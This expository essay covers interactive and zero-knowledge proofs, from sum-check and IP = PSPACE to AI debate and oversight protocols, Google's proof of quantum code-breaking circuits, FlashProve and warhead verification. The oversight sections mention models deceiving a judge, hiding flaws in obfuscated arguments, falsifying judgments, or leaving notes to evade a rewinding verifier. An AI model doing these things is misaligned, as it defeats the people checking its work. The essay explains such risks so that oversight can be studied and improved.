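The prover claims that the four values of g with *x* and *y* each equal to 0 or 1 add up to 7. This is true, since the values are 0, 1, 2 and 4. Four numbers are easy to add, but the method also works for quadrillions, so suppose that the verifier can calculate g only once.

1. The prover adds up g over both values of *y* and leaves *x* as an unknown, X. This gives g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 2X + (3X + 1), so the prover sends 5X + 1.
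2. The verifier puts in X = 0 and X = 1 and checks that the results add up to the claimed total: 1 + 6 = 7.
3. The verifier picks a random value for *x* from 0 to 16, say 5. The prover's formula gives 5 × 5 + 1 = 26 = 9, so g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) should be 9.
4. The prover sends a formula for g(5, Y), which is 6Y + 10.
5. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9: 10 + 16 = 26 = 9.
6. The verifier picks a random value for *y*, say 3. The formula gives 6 × 3 + 10 = 28 = 11. The verifier now calculates g(5, 3) = 15 + 10 + 3 = 28 = 11. The two agree, and the verifier accepts.

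Each round halves the number of terms in the claim, from four to two and then to one, which the verifier can check directly.

Now suppose the prover claims a total of 8. The true formula, 5X + 1, would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different one. For example, 6X + 1 passes because 1 + 7 = 8. Both formulas are straight lines, and two different lines agree at most at one of the 17 possible values of X. These two agree only at 0. If the verifier picks 5, the false line gives 31, which is 14 modulo 17, but the true value is 9.

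The prover now has to defend a second false total, 14, with a second false line. It could send 11Y + 10, which passes because 10 + 21 = 31 = 14. This line agrees with the true one, 6Y + 10, only at Y = 0. If the verifier picks 3, the false line gives 43 = 9, but g(5, 3) is 11, so the verifier rejects the claim.

A cheating prover escapes detection only if the verifier happens to pick a value where the false line and the true one agree. The chance is at most 1/17 in each round, so at most 2/17, or about 12 per cent, over both rounds.

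The prover must send each line before it learns the verifier's next choice. If it knew the verifier would pick 5, it could send 3X + 11. This line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 8, and its value at 5 is 9, which is correct. The prover could then answer honestly and pass.

### Proving that something never happens

Sum-check can also prove some universal claims. Suppose that a lock has 50 switches and the prover claims that no combination opens it. There are about a quadrillion combinations. Write 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and translate the wiring into algebra:

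*x* and *y* → *xy*

not *x* → 1 − *x*

*x* or *y* → *x* + *y* − *xy*

The resulting polynomial equals 1 for any combination that opens the lock and 0 for any other. Its sum over all combinations is therefore the number of combinations that open the lock, and the prover has to show that this sum is 0.

The two sides use the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 instead of 17. It is larger than the number of combinations, so a count above 0 cannot be mistaken for 0. If no switch appears more than ten times in the wiring formula, each of the prover's messages is a polynomial of degree at most 10, and two different such polynomials agree at no more than ten values. Over 50 rounds, a false claim goes undetected with probability at most 500 ÷ (2⁶¹ − 1), or about one in 4.6 quadrillion. After reading 50 short polynomials and working through the wiring formula once, the verifier can be almost certain that no combination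 works, even though it does not know why none does.

### IP = PSPACE and its limits

Interactive proofs can settle a wide range of questions. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with unlimited time but with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a verifier can check the answer by questioning a prover, where the verifier's running time is limited in the same way as the memory in PSPACE. Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, states that the two classes contain the same problems.

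One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. A written winning strategy might need a reply to every sequence of the opponent's moves. If the opponent has two options on each of 50 turns, there are about a quadrillion sequences. An interactive proof can establish that a winning strategy exists without writing it out.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power. This strengthens soundness, because even such a prover can get a false claim accepted only by luck, but it weakens completeness, because an honest prover may need that power to defend a true claim. If the lock had 300 switches, a prover who added up the terms one by one would have to add about 10⁹⁰ of them, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

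Doubly-efficient proofs remove this difficulty for feasible computations. The honest prover does only moderately more work than the computation requires, and the verifier does far less. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses one such construction, by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, which treats the computation as layers of simple operations, each taking its inputs from the layer below. The verifier uses sum-check to reduce a claim about the top layer to a claim about the next one down, and repeats this until it reaches a claim about the original input, which it can check itself. The verifier's work grows mainly with the length of the input and the number of layers, so the saving is large when many operations can run in parallel and small when the computation is one long chain.

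### When the computation depends on human judgment

All these methods need an exact mathematical description of the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider an AI model that drafts a long legal contract, where a passage is correct only if a competent person would judge it so. No one can write a formula for that judgment. The lack of a formula is a serious obstacle because sum-check evaluated g at *x* = 5, although the original claim concerned only 0 and 1. A lawyer can answer yes or no when asked whether a clause is acceptable, but no question to the lawyer corresponds to *x* = 5.

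Theorists use the word "oracle" for a person or database that a computation consults for answers, like the lawyer, and not for a question-answering AI. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that may consult an arbitrary oracle.

### Debate between two models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses, exactly one of which is bad. A lawyer who reads 100 clauses at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. If an opposing model points to the clause, the lawyer has to read only that one.

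The 2018 version of debate assumed the honest model could do an enormous amount of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced "doubly-efficient" debate in 2024 to remove this assumption. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest model needs only slightly more than *T* steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the computation is. In the simplest case, one model writes out every step, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and a person judges that step.

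This works only if one of the models is honest and able to find the error. Chen and colleagues doubt we can count on either. If two models share a blind spot, or have both learned to deceive the judge, neither will point to the bad clause.

An honest model may also fail to find the error in an argument, even when it correctly identifies the conclusion as false. Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. If a dishonest model presents 1,000 plausible steps that lead to a false conclusion, an opponent that can't locate the wrong step has only a one in 1,000 chance of guessing it.

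The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this problem by ruling out arguments that a small error could overturn. In the paper's example, Alice defends a claim that is true if most published papers support it, and she says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted as support. Her opponent, Bob, can check one of those at random and has at least a one in four chance of exposing her. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single wrongly counted paper could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she then loses.

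Alice therefore loses even if exactly 50 papers support her, unless she finds a sturdier argument. The number of runs needed also multiplies as the debate goes deeper. If checking each paper requires another vote of the same kind, and so on for five levels, Bob's chance of exposing a lie in one run may fall to (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. By the rule of three, about 3,000 runs would give him a 95 per cent chance of exposing it at least once. That is still far less work than checking all 99⁵, or 9.5 billion, items at the bottom. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better.

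Experiments with real debates have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with AI judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent (p = 0.044), but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent (p = 0.068). Neither result is strong evidence by itself, because so many comparisons will produce a few results like these by chance.

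### A single prover and a few human judgments

Chen and colleagues do not use the second model. Their method cannot work for every computation, because Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan have proved that no such method exists. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) explain in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* that a cheating prover can change one human judgment and carry out every other step correctly. A verifier who checks only a few judgments will probably miss the change, even if that judgment decides the result.

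Chen and colleagues therefore require one of two conditions. The first is robustness, meaning that the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the judgments were wrong. Suppose a computation uses 10,000 judgments and can tolerate errors in 10 per cent of them. To reach a false result, the prover must falsify more than 1,000. A verifier who checks 44 at random will miss them all less than 1 per cent of the time, since 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097. With the same tolerance, 44 checks would still be enough for a computation that used 10 million judgments.

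The verifier must also stop the prover from changing the judgments after learning which ones the verifier will check. In one version of the method, the prover first sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of its full list of questions and answers. It then proves that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed result. After this proof, the verifier chooses entries at random, and a person answers those questions afresh. This version is sound only against provers with limited computing power, because an unlimited one could find a second list with the same fingerprint. Chen and colleagues give another version that is sound against any prover but requires more work from the verifier.

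The robustness condition excludes a contract with one bad clause, although contracts are one of the paper's motivating examples. The paper suggests that repetition could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority view. This would reduce the effect of careless answers, but it would not make the contract robust as the proof requires. If five people judge each of the 10,000 clauses, there are 50,000 judgments, and the prover can hide the bad clause by falsifying three of the five judgments about it. The verifier would have to check about 32,000 judgments, more than three times the original number of clauses, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those three. Many safety claims are fragile in the same way. Debate works better in such cases if an honest opponent can find the flaw.

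The second condition is that the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. The verifier can then evaluate the oracle at a random point, as in sum-check, and needs only one query. This condition allows fragile computations but excludes ordinary human judgment, because a person can answer only real questions and a random point usually doesn't correspond to one. It suits databases better, since a standard technique can turn any database into such a polynomial. However, the verifier then needs a reliable way to get the polynomial's value at points that aren't database entries.

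Goldwasser and Kalai offer a third option, in which whoever supplies an answer also signs it digitally. The prover can then produce a short certificate that anyone can check without asking further questions, even if the result depends on a single answer. But a signature only shows who gave an answer, so the answer could still be wrong. The method also saves no human effort the first time, because someone has to answer every question the computation uses and sign each answer.

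All three options assume that the verifier has a description of the computation. Chen and colleagues list the case where people do not know how to perform the task at all as an open problem. An AI model that proposes a cure by its own method is an example, because the verifier has no agreed procedure to check the model's work against.

### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier who controls the computer on which an AI model runs. The verifier saves a copy of the model's state, asks one question, restores the copy and asks the next, which would be impossible with a human witness. The model cannot fit its answers to one another because it has no memory of the other questions. Rewinding replaces the cryptographic fingerprint, whose security depends on unproven assumptions. The method fails if the model can leave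 itself notes somewhere the verifier does not rewind.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small AI program that tries to recognize a digit from only six of its pixels and is right 59 per cent of the time. The computation ran this program on many random sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a particular digit. The largest runs used 67 million sets. The verifier called the program about 80 times and took 1.9 milliseconds, compared with about 16 milliseconds for the full computation. The chance of accepting a false result was less than one in a trillion. The prover took about 60 times as long as the computation alone.

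These figures show that the protocol runs and that the verifier's work grows slowly. They provide little evidence about difficult tasks, because the researchers chose 50 images for which the vote was robust. The researchers acknowledge that a verifier could have estimated such a simple vote without a prover by sampling about 80 sets of pixels. The protocol would be more useful if later questions depended on earlier answers, but the experiment did not include such a case.

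### Whether the judgments are right

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that debate and single-prover proofs treat human judgments as the definition of a correct answer. In their model, the human verifier sometimes makes mistakes. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but also gives the verifier another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If the colour-blind man misremembers 2 per cent of his swaps, he will reject an honest friend in about a third of 20-round tests, because 0.98²⁰ is about 0.67.

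They also report simulations in which one AI model answered 198 difficult science questions and a second model challenged its answers. The table compares the answers that the second model accepted unchanged with all the others.

| Prover and verifier | Accepted unchanged: correct | All others: correct | Wrong first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 7 of 47 |
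| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 2 of 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 |

Acceptance was a useful sign of accuracy for the first two pairs, but for the third, the difference could be due to chance. None of these verifiers followed a protocol with a proven error bound. No people took part, so the simulations do not show how well a human verifier would do.

Even a perfect verifier would confirm only that the result follows from the judgments and the description of the computation. Sum-check could show that a computer had correctly solved a set of equations for how a drug spreads through the body, but not that the equations describe real bodies accurately. Suppose that in early 1993 a prover had combined thousands of expert judgments about fialuridine's animal tests and concluded that patients could safely take it for six months. Checking a random sample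 would have confirmed that the experts held those opinions, and the computation might have been robust to errors in a tenth of them. But the animal tests had misled all the experts in the same way, so this robustness would not have prevented the wrong conclusion.

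## Google's zero-knowledge proof of a code-breaking circuit

A computer can check a claim about a circuit without expert judgment, by running the circuit and comparing its outputs with the right answers. But the circuit's owner may want to keep it secret. In March 2026, Google Quantum AI and its partners announced quantum circuits that need far fewer resources than earlier ones to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much web traffic. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) published a proof that they had the circuits, without revealing them.

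In elliptic-curve cryptography, a private key is a whole number *k*. The matching public key is a point on a curve, the sum of *k* copies of a fixed starting point under a special rule for adding points. Computing the public key from *k* is quick, and so is checking a proposed *k*, but nobody knows a practical way to find *k* from the public key on an ordinary computer. A large enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm, which dates from 1994, but no one has built such a machine.

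Babbush and colleagues at Google estimated what two versions of the attack would require. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits (units of quantum memory protected against errors) and 90 million Toffoli gates (operations that largely determine the running time). The other needs 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The team calculates that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough for either, compared with about 9 million in an earlier estimate. The attack would take roughly 20 minutes, but a thief could do half of the work before seeing the victim's public key. The remaining 9 to 12 minutes is close to the ten minutes the Bitcoin network takes, on average, to record a payment, so the thief might be able to redirect a payment before it is recorded.

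The team withheld the circuits because attackers could one day use them. Staying silent would also have been risky, because people who think an attack needs a far larger quantum computer may put off replacing their cryptography. The team also needed to support its claim with evidence. Babbush and Neven (2026) argue in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that an unsupported estimate can itself amount to an attack, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence.

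### What zero knowledge means

The certificate for 8051 shows that the number is composite by revealing its factors, but the colour-blind man's test of his friend reveals much less. He knows each time whether he swapped the balls, so he knows in advance what an honest friend will answer. He could write down ten coin tosses and ten correct answers without running the test, and nobody could distinguish this from the record of a real one. He therefore learns nothing from her answers except that she can tell the balls apart.

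Cryptographers use this observation to define zero-knowledge. A proof is zero-knowledge if a procedure without the secret, called a simulator, could have produced everything the verifier sees. Simulated records must occur with the same probabilities as real ones, or be so similar that no feasible computation can tell them apart. This must hold even for verifiers who break the rules. The ball test fails this requirement because if the man shuffled the balls without keeping track and then asked whether he had swapped them, her answer would tell him something he didn't know.

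A record that anyone could fake can still convince the verifier, because the simulator has an advantage that a real prover lacks. The man at home already knows how the coin fell when he writes down the answer, but his friend has to answer without seeing the coin.

### From a conversation to a file

Google could not answer random questions from every reader, so it needed a proof in the form of a file. The usual method, the Fiat-Shamir heuristic, replaces the verifier's coin flips with a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if one character of the file changes. The prover must calculate each "random" question from a hash of everything it has already committed to, so it cannot choose a convenient question, and anyone can recalculate the questions later.

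Google wrote a checking program, published it, and ran it on each secret circuit. The program does four things:

1. It calculates a hash of the circuit and publishes it, which commits Google to that circuit.
2. It generates 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own contents.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input, compares the results with the right answers, and counts the gates and qubits.
4. It finishes normally only if every answer is right and the counts are within the stated limits.

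An ordinary computer can simulate these circuits because they belong to a restricted class. Quantum circuits in general would be far too hard.

Google then had to prove that it had run the program honestly. It used SP1, a "zero-knowledge virtual machine", which can prove that someone ran a given program on a secret input and got a given output. For example, a program might check that two secret numbers are both greater than 1 and multiply to 8051. A proof that the check passed would show that the person who ran the program knows two factors of 8051, without revealing that they are 83 and 97.

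SP1 imitates a simple processor and records its state at every step. Each state must follow from the previous one by fixed rules, which SP1 expresses as equations so that a verifier can test them at random points, much as in sum-check. Google's run took billions of steps. SP1 divided them into pieces of about 4 million instructions, proved each piece, and then compressed those proofs into one by proving that they were all valid. The compressed proof is not zero-knowledge, so SP1 put it inside a Groth16 proof, which is. The result is a few hundred bytes long. Its soundness depends on the prover having limited computing power, and on the people who set up the system having destroyed secret numbers that would have let them forge proofs.

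### What Google proved

The proof covers one subroutine of the attack, which adds two points on the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. Google had circuits for two versions, one designed to use fewer qubits and the other to use fewer gates.

| | Low-qubit circuit | Low-gate circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits, at most | 1,175 | 1,425 |
| Toffoli gates, average per test, at most | 2.7 million | 2.1 million |
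| Total operations, at most | 17 million | 17 million |
| Test inputs, all answered correctly | 9,024 | 9,024 |

The figures for the whole attack follow from a standard calculation. The attack adds points 28 times, and each addition also needs 3 × 2¹⁶, or 196,608, gates to look up values in a table. For the low-qubit circuit, this gives

28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million gates

which is within the announced 90 million. The table lookups also need 16 more qubits, for a total of 1,191.

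The proof does not cover this calculation, so readers have to accept it on other grounds. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that the proof would not reveal a mistake elsewhere in the attack. The estimate of 500,000 physical qubits also assumes that engineers can keep error rates as low in a huge machine as they have in small ones. Babbush and colleagues have good reason to regard the calculation as routine, since researchers have used its components for years. They acknowledge that the proof reveals that their method adds points with a classical reversible circuit and uses table lookups, but say that neither fact would surprise an expert.

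### How much 9,024 tests can show

If a circuit gives a wrong answer on a fraction *e* of inputs, it passes 9,024 independent random tests with probability (1 − *e*)⁹⁰²⁴.

| Share of inputs with a wrong answer | Chance of passing all 9,024 tests | Average number of attempts needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 2 × 10³⁹ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00012 | 8,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.41 | 2.5 |
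| 1 in 100,000 | 0.91 | 1.1 |

By the rule of three, 9,024 clean tests would normally give 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 in 3,000. Google claims only that the circuit is right on at least 99 per cent of inputs, because the tests depend on the circuit's contents. A dishonest prover could make a trivial change that doesn't affect how the circuit works, get a new set of tests, and repeat this until the circuit happened to pass. As the last column shows, this would take about 8,300 attempts with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, which is feasible, but more attempts than any computer could make with an error rate of 1 in 100.

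*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest where this worry arose in practice. Competitors designed better circuits for the same task, and the contest copied Google's method of testing. Its software gave each competitor 2⁴⁸ harmless variations to try. Someone with enough computing time to try them all could expect to hide an error rate of up to about 0.37 per cent. The organizers therefore retested a sample of the accepted circuits on 50,000 inputs that did not depend on the circuit, and found that the error rates were still small.

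### Why a code-breaker can tolerate errors

Shor's algorithm works on a vast number of inputs at once. According to Babbush and colleagues, if 1 per cent of the resulting values are wrong, the algorithm fails at most 1 per cent of the time. The attack adds points 28 times, so in a simple worst case, a 1 per cent error rate in each addition would make it fail 28 per cent of the time. Symbolic Software complains that Google's paper does not explain how errors accumulate over the whole attack. But even a 28 per cent failure rate would protect few people, because the thief can check a proposed private key instantly and rerun the attack if it is wrong. Success would take about 1.4 runs on average.

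A medical device might not tolerate errors like these. Suppose an insulin pump calculates a dose every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year, and its software is wrong on 1 reading in 100,000. The software would have a 91 per cent chance of passing Google's test, and would then give each patient about one wrong dose a year. Nobody can take back a dose and rerun the calculation. The errors might also occur mostly at very low glucose readings, when a wrong dose is most dangerous, and tests on random readings would include few of those.

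### The forged proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that seemed to describe a far better circuit, and Google's verification software accepted it. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the circuit's figures as 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates.

Keegan Ryan, a researcher at Trail of Bits, had found memory-safety and logic errors in Google's checking program and used them to make it report false resource counts. Trail of Bits had made no advance in quantum computing. The circuit behind the forged proof actually used about 6 million Toffoli gates, and it could not have run on a quantum computer because it broke a basic rule of quantum computing.

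The cryptography worked, and the proof correctly established that the checking program had finished normally and produced those figures. But the program, which was part of the trusted base, had bugs. Lean's kernel had a similar problem when it accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, but anyone could inspect that disproof and find the trick. Here, the zero-knowledge proof hid the forged circuit as thoroughly as it hid Google's, and Trail of Bits says nothing in the file would have distinguished the forgery from a real breakthrough.

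Google corrected the program and issued new proofs for its circuits. According to the publication record of Babbush and colleagues, the 15 April revision fixes a bug that had allowed an attack on the proof's soundness. Trail of Bits accepts that Google's scientific claims were unaffected. It also credits Google with making it possible to discover the errors, because Ryan could find them only by studying the simulator and instructions that Google had published. Someone who wants to keep a deliverable secret therefore has a strong reason to publish as much as possible about the checker.

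Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust instead of removing it. Readers of Google's paper did not have to trust the physicists' account of their circuits, but they did have to trust a programming language, a compiler, SP1 and the mathematics behind Groth16. That mathematics relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge the proof. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge the irony that their proof will become worthless as evidence at about the time quantum computers can break elliptic-curve cryptography, as they warn.

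### How long the secret lasted

The design of such a circuit stayed secret for about two months, until Schrottenloher (2026) published designs and code in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* for circuits that need similar resources to Google's. He worked at the French research institute Inria and had no access to Google's circuits. By late July, more than 100 people working with AI agents in the contest that Long and colleagues describe had produced better circuits. Their best score, the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, was less than half of Google's.

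That comparison makes the contest's circuits look slightly better than they are, because they solved an easier version of the problem, in which one of the two points is an ordinary number rather than quantum data. Long and colleagues therefore adapted the best circuit to the version required for the attack.

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Errors in random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, low-qubit | at most 1,175 | at most 2.7 million | 0 in 9,024 |
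| Schrottenloher, low-qubit | 1,192 | about 2.4 million | 0 in 10,000 |
| Long and colleagues, adapted | 1,162 | about 1.7 million | 191 in 100,000 |

The counting rules differ a little, and Schrottenloher simulated blocks of arithmetic instead of individual gates. The adapted circuit also makes more errors, although an attacker could tolerate them. A later paper, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), describes an open circuit that made no errors in 100,000 new tests. Including table lookups, it needs 1,419 qubits and 1.36 million gates, compared with Google's low-gate limits of 1,441 and 2.3 million.

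These open circuits are better evidence for Google's warning than the proof was, because anyone can count their gates with different software, look for mistakes and improve the design. Symbolic Software had argued in the spring that Google's method reduced other researchers from auditors to verifiers of a claim Google had chosen, and had called for independent teams to reproduce the result.

### The argument over publishing this way

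The sharpest criticism came from Craig Gidney, one of Google's own authors. He had found the better way of adding points in 2025 and intended to publish it as usual, until others questioned whether that was wise. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Gidney writes that the team did not expect the secret to last the year. Four months before the announcement, they had published a way to multiply on a quantum computer with fewer resources, in work on a different algorithm. Multiplication is also the most resource-intensive part of adding points, so a reader only had to connect the two papers, as Schrottenloher did.

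Gidney gives three reasons why such secrets would leak even without a clue like this. The first is that announcing a secret attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Google's paper led directly to the contest.

Another is that knowing a solution exists can make it much easier to find. As a student, George Dantzig solved two open problems in statistics because he had mistaken them for homework. Researchers who know that a circuit with 1,175 qubits exists will keep looking for it, when they might otherwise have assumed it was impossible and given up.

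Gidney's last reason is that a zero-knowledge proof hides the solution but identifies the people who have it, so a criminal or a government could force them to reveal it. He thinks this would make such a proof idiotic in a world where large quantum computers already existed. He concludes, "We should just publish openly."

The method still has some merit, because Google's readers needed to know how large a machine the attack required but did not need to run the circuit themselves. The proof gave them a credible figure in March, when the alternatives were making an unsupported claim or publishing the circuit. Symbolic Software disliked the method but, after examining the evidence, told all its clients to design new systems with cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. Babbush and Neven urged other teams to disclose their results in the same way.

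Gidney's first two reasons also apply to any announcement that leaves out the details, with or without a proof. Anthropic and OpenAI face the same risk with the cryptographic weaknesses they have announced but not published. The only way to avoid this risk entirely is to announce nothing, which would also leave defenders uninformed.

The value of hiding the method depends on how long it has to stay secret. For ordinary software, Trail of Bits recommends releasing a fix first and publishing the details about 30 days later, so that users have time to install the fix. Two months of secrecy would be enough for that. But replacing the cryptography in blockchains, passports and hardware will take years, and Google's target for its own migration is 2029. For those systems, the proof was useful as a warning but did little to keep the method from attackers. The early leak probably did no direct harm,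 since nobody yet has a quantum computer that could run the circuits.

### Proving which model gave an answer

The same techniques can show where an answer came from. A person who sends a question to a commercial AI model usually cannot tell whether that model answered it, because the provider might have used a cheaper model or an intruder might have altered the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that produces a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model generated a particular reply.

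The provider first commits to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and then attaches a proof to each reply. The customer can use the proof to check that the reply came from the committed weights without seeing them.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives performance figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion weights that uses around 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The commitment takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. After that, one high-end graphics processor can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor takes 17 to 21 seconds to check it. Each processor does about 72 times as much work per token as it would running the model normally, or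 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

This is expensive, but it is a large improvement on an earlier system, zkGPT. *zkComposer* (2026) found that zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the model had generated in less than a tenth of a second. That is about 1,560 times as long, although the models and machines were different. A provider could not afford to prove every reply at 72 times the normal cost, but it might prove a few that matter, or a random sample that customers choose after receiving the replies.

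Without the zero-knowledge property, a proof can leak secret information. *Sable* (2026) describes a rival system whose proofs reveal some values from inside the computation. This is harmless if the weights are already public, but if they were secret, a version of the system that reused one commitment would leak them after about 20,000 proofs.

FlashProve's developers also guarded against the kind of error that Trail of Bits had exploited. They used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and wrote one verifier in Lean and a faster one in C++. The two agreed on every test proof. But according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them. The program that produces the proofs is not formally verified. A bug there should not get a false claim past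 a sound verifier, but it could leak the secret weights.

A proof of origin does not show that the answer is correct. If a model replies that 8053 is composite, FlashProve can prove beyond reasonable doubt that the reply came from that model, even though 8053 is prime. The commitment also does not show that the model is good, since a provider could commit to an unreliable model or one with a hidden fault. The proof is most useful when someone has already tested the committed model, because tests are of little use to customers if the provider can secretly substitute another model afterwards.

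## Warhead inspection: confirming a physical object without seeing its design

FlashProve can tie a reply to one particular model because a model's weights are numbers, and a provider can commit to numbers exactly. Nobody can calculate the hash of a physical object, so someone has to measure two objects to show that they are the same, and the measurements may reveal secret information. Physicists have been working on this problem for nuclear warheads, whose design is secret.

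At the beginning of 2025, nine countries had about 12,100 warheads, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026). Past treaties between the United States and Russia mostly relied on counting the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry warheads. New START, the last of these treaties, expired in February 2026. No state has yet tried to verify warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another state, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026).

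If a future treaty required a country to dismantle warheads, the country could take apart a fake and hide the real one, so inspectors need evidence that each object is a real warhead. But the host country cannot let them see the design, because revealing it could weaken the host's own deterrent or help other countries build weapons. Many people also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids sharing it.

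One solution is to check only a few agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, object that the host then knows exactly which fakes will pass. Comparing each item in detail with a warhead already accepted as genuine is more reliable, but the measurements are secret. Earlier inspection systems hid them behind an "information barrier", a computer that analyses the data and shows only a green or red light. The host then has to worry that the computer is recording secrets, and the inspector has to worry that someone has rigged the light.

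### Topping up a secret count

Glaser and his co-authors introduce their alternative with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts a large random number of marbles in each pair, the same number in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, unless Alice rigged the last pair. If she rigged one pair, there is a one in ten chance that Bob leaves it until last.

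*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, which the same three researchers published in *Nature* in 2014, applies this idea to neutrons. A beam passes through the warhead, and detectors behind it record how many neutrons get through. Each detector is a tube of gel full of tiny droplets, and a neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble that stays in place. The detector needs no electronics, and the host can put bubbles in it before the inspection. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out a procedure that comes down to six steps:

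1. The two sides take a reference warhead from a randomly selected deployment site. They seal it and the items for inspection in containers and guard them on the way to the test.
2. They agree on the number of bubbles a detector would record with nothing in the beam, say 1,000.
3. The inspector announces the angle of the container and the detector positions she wants to use.
4. The host, who knows the design, works out how many bubbles a real warhead would produce at each position. Suppose the answer at one position is 700. The host privately preloads two detectors with about 300 bubbles each.
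5. The host hands over both detectors, covered so that nobody can see the bubbles. The inspector chooses which one to put behind the reference and which behind the item.
6. They expose both detectors to the beam and count the bubbles.

A genuine item adds about 700 bubbles to the 300 preloaded bubbles, so both detectors read about 1,000. Where the warhead lets more neutrons through and the expected count is 850, the preload is 150, so the total is again 1,000. If the items match, every detector gives the same reading, apart from random noise. A substitute that adds 800 bubbles instead of 700 gives a reading of 1,100.

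Counts like these vary by about the square root of their average, which is 32 for an average of 1,000. A genuine item would produce a count of 1,100 or more only about once in 1,000 measurements. A closer imitation that adds 710 bubbles would produce a count of about 1,010, well within the normal variation. The inspector would need to add up about 90 exposures before the difference reached three standard deviations.

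### Why a flat reading reveals nothing

The inspector knows before the test that a genuine item will read about 1,000. She could make up realistic results at home by drawing random numbers with that average, so she learns only that the items match when she sees the real ones. This is the same test for zero knowledge that applied to the colour-blind man's coin tosses.

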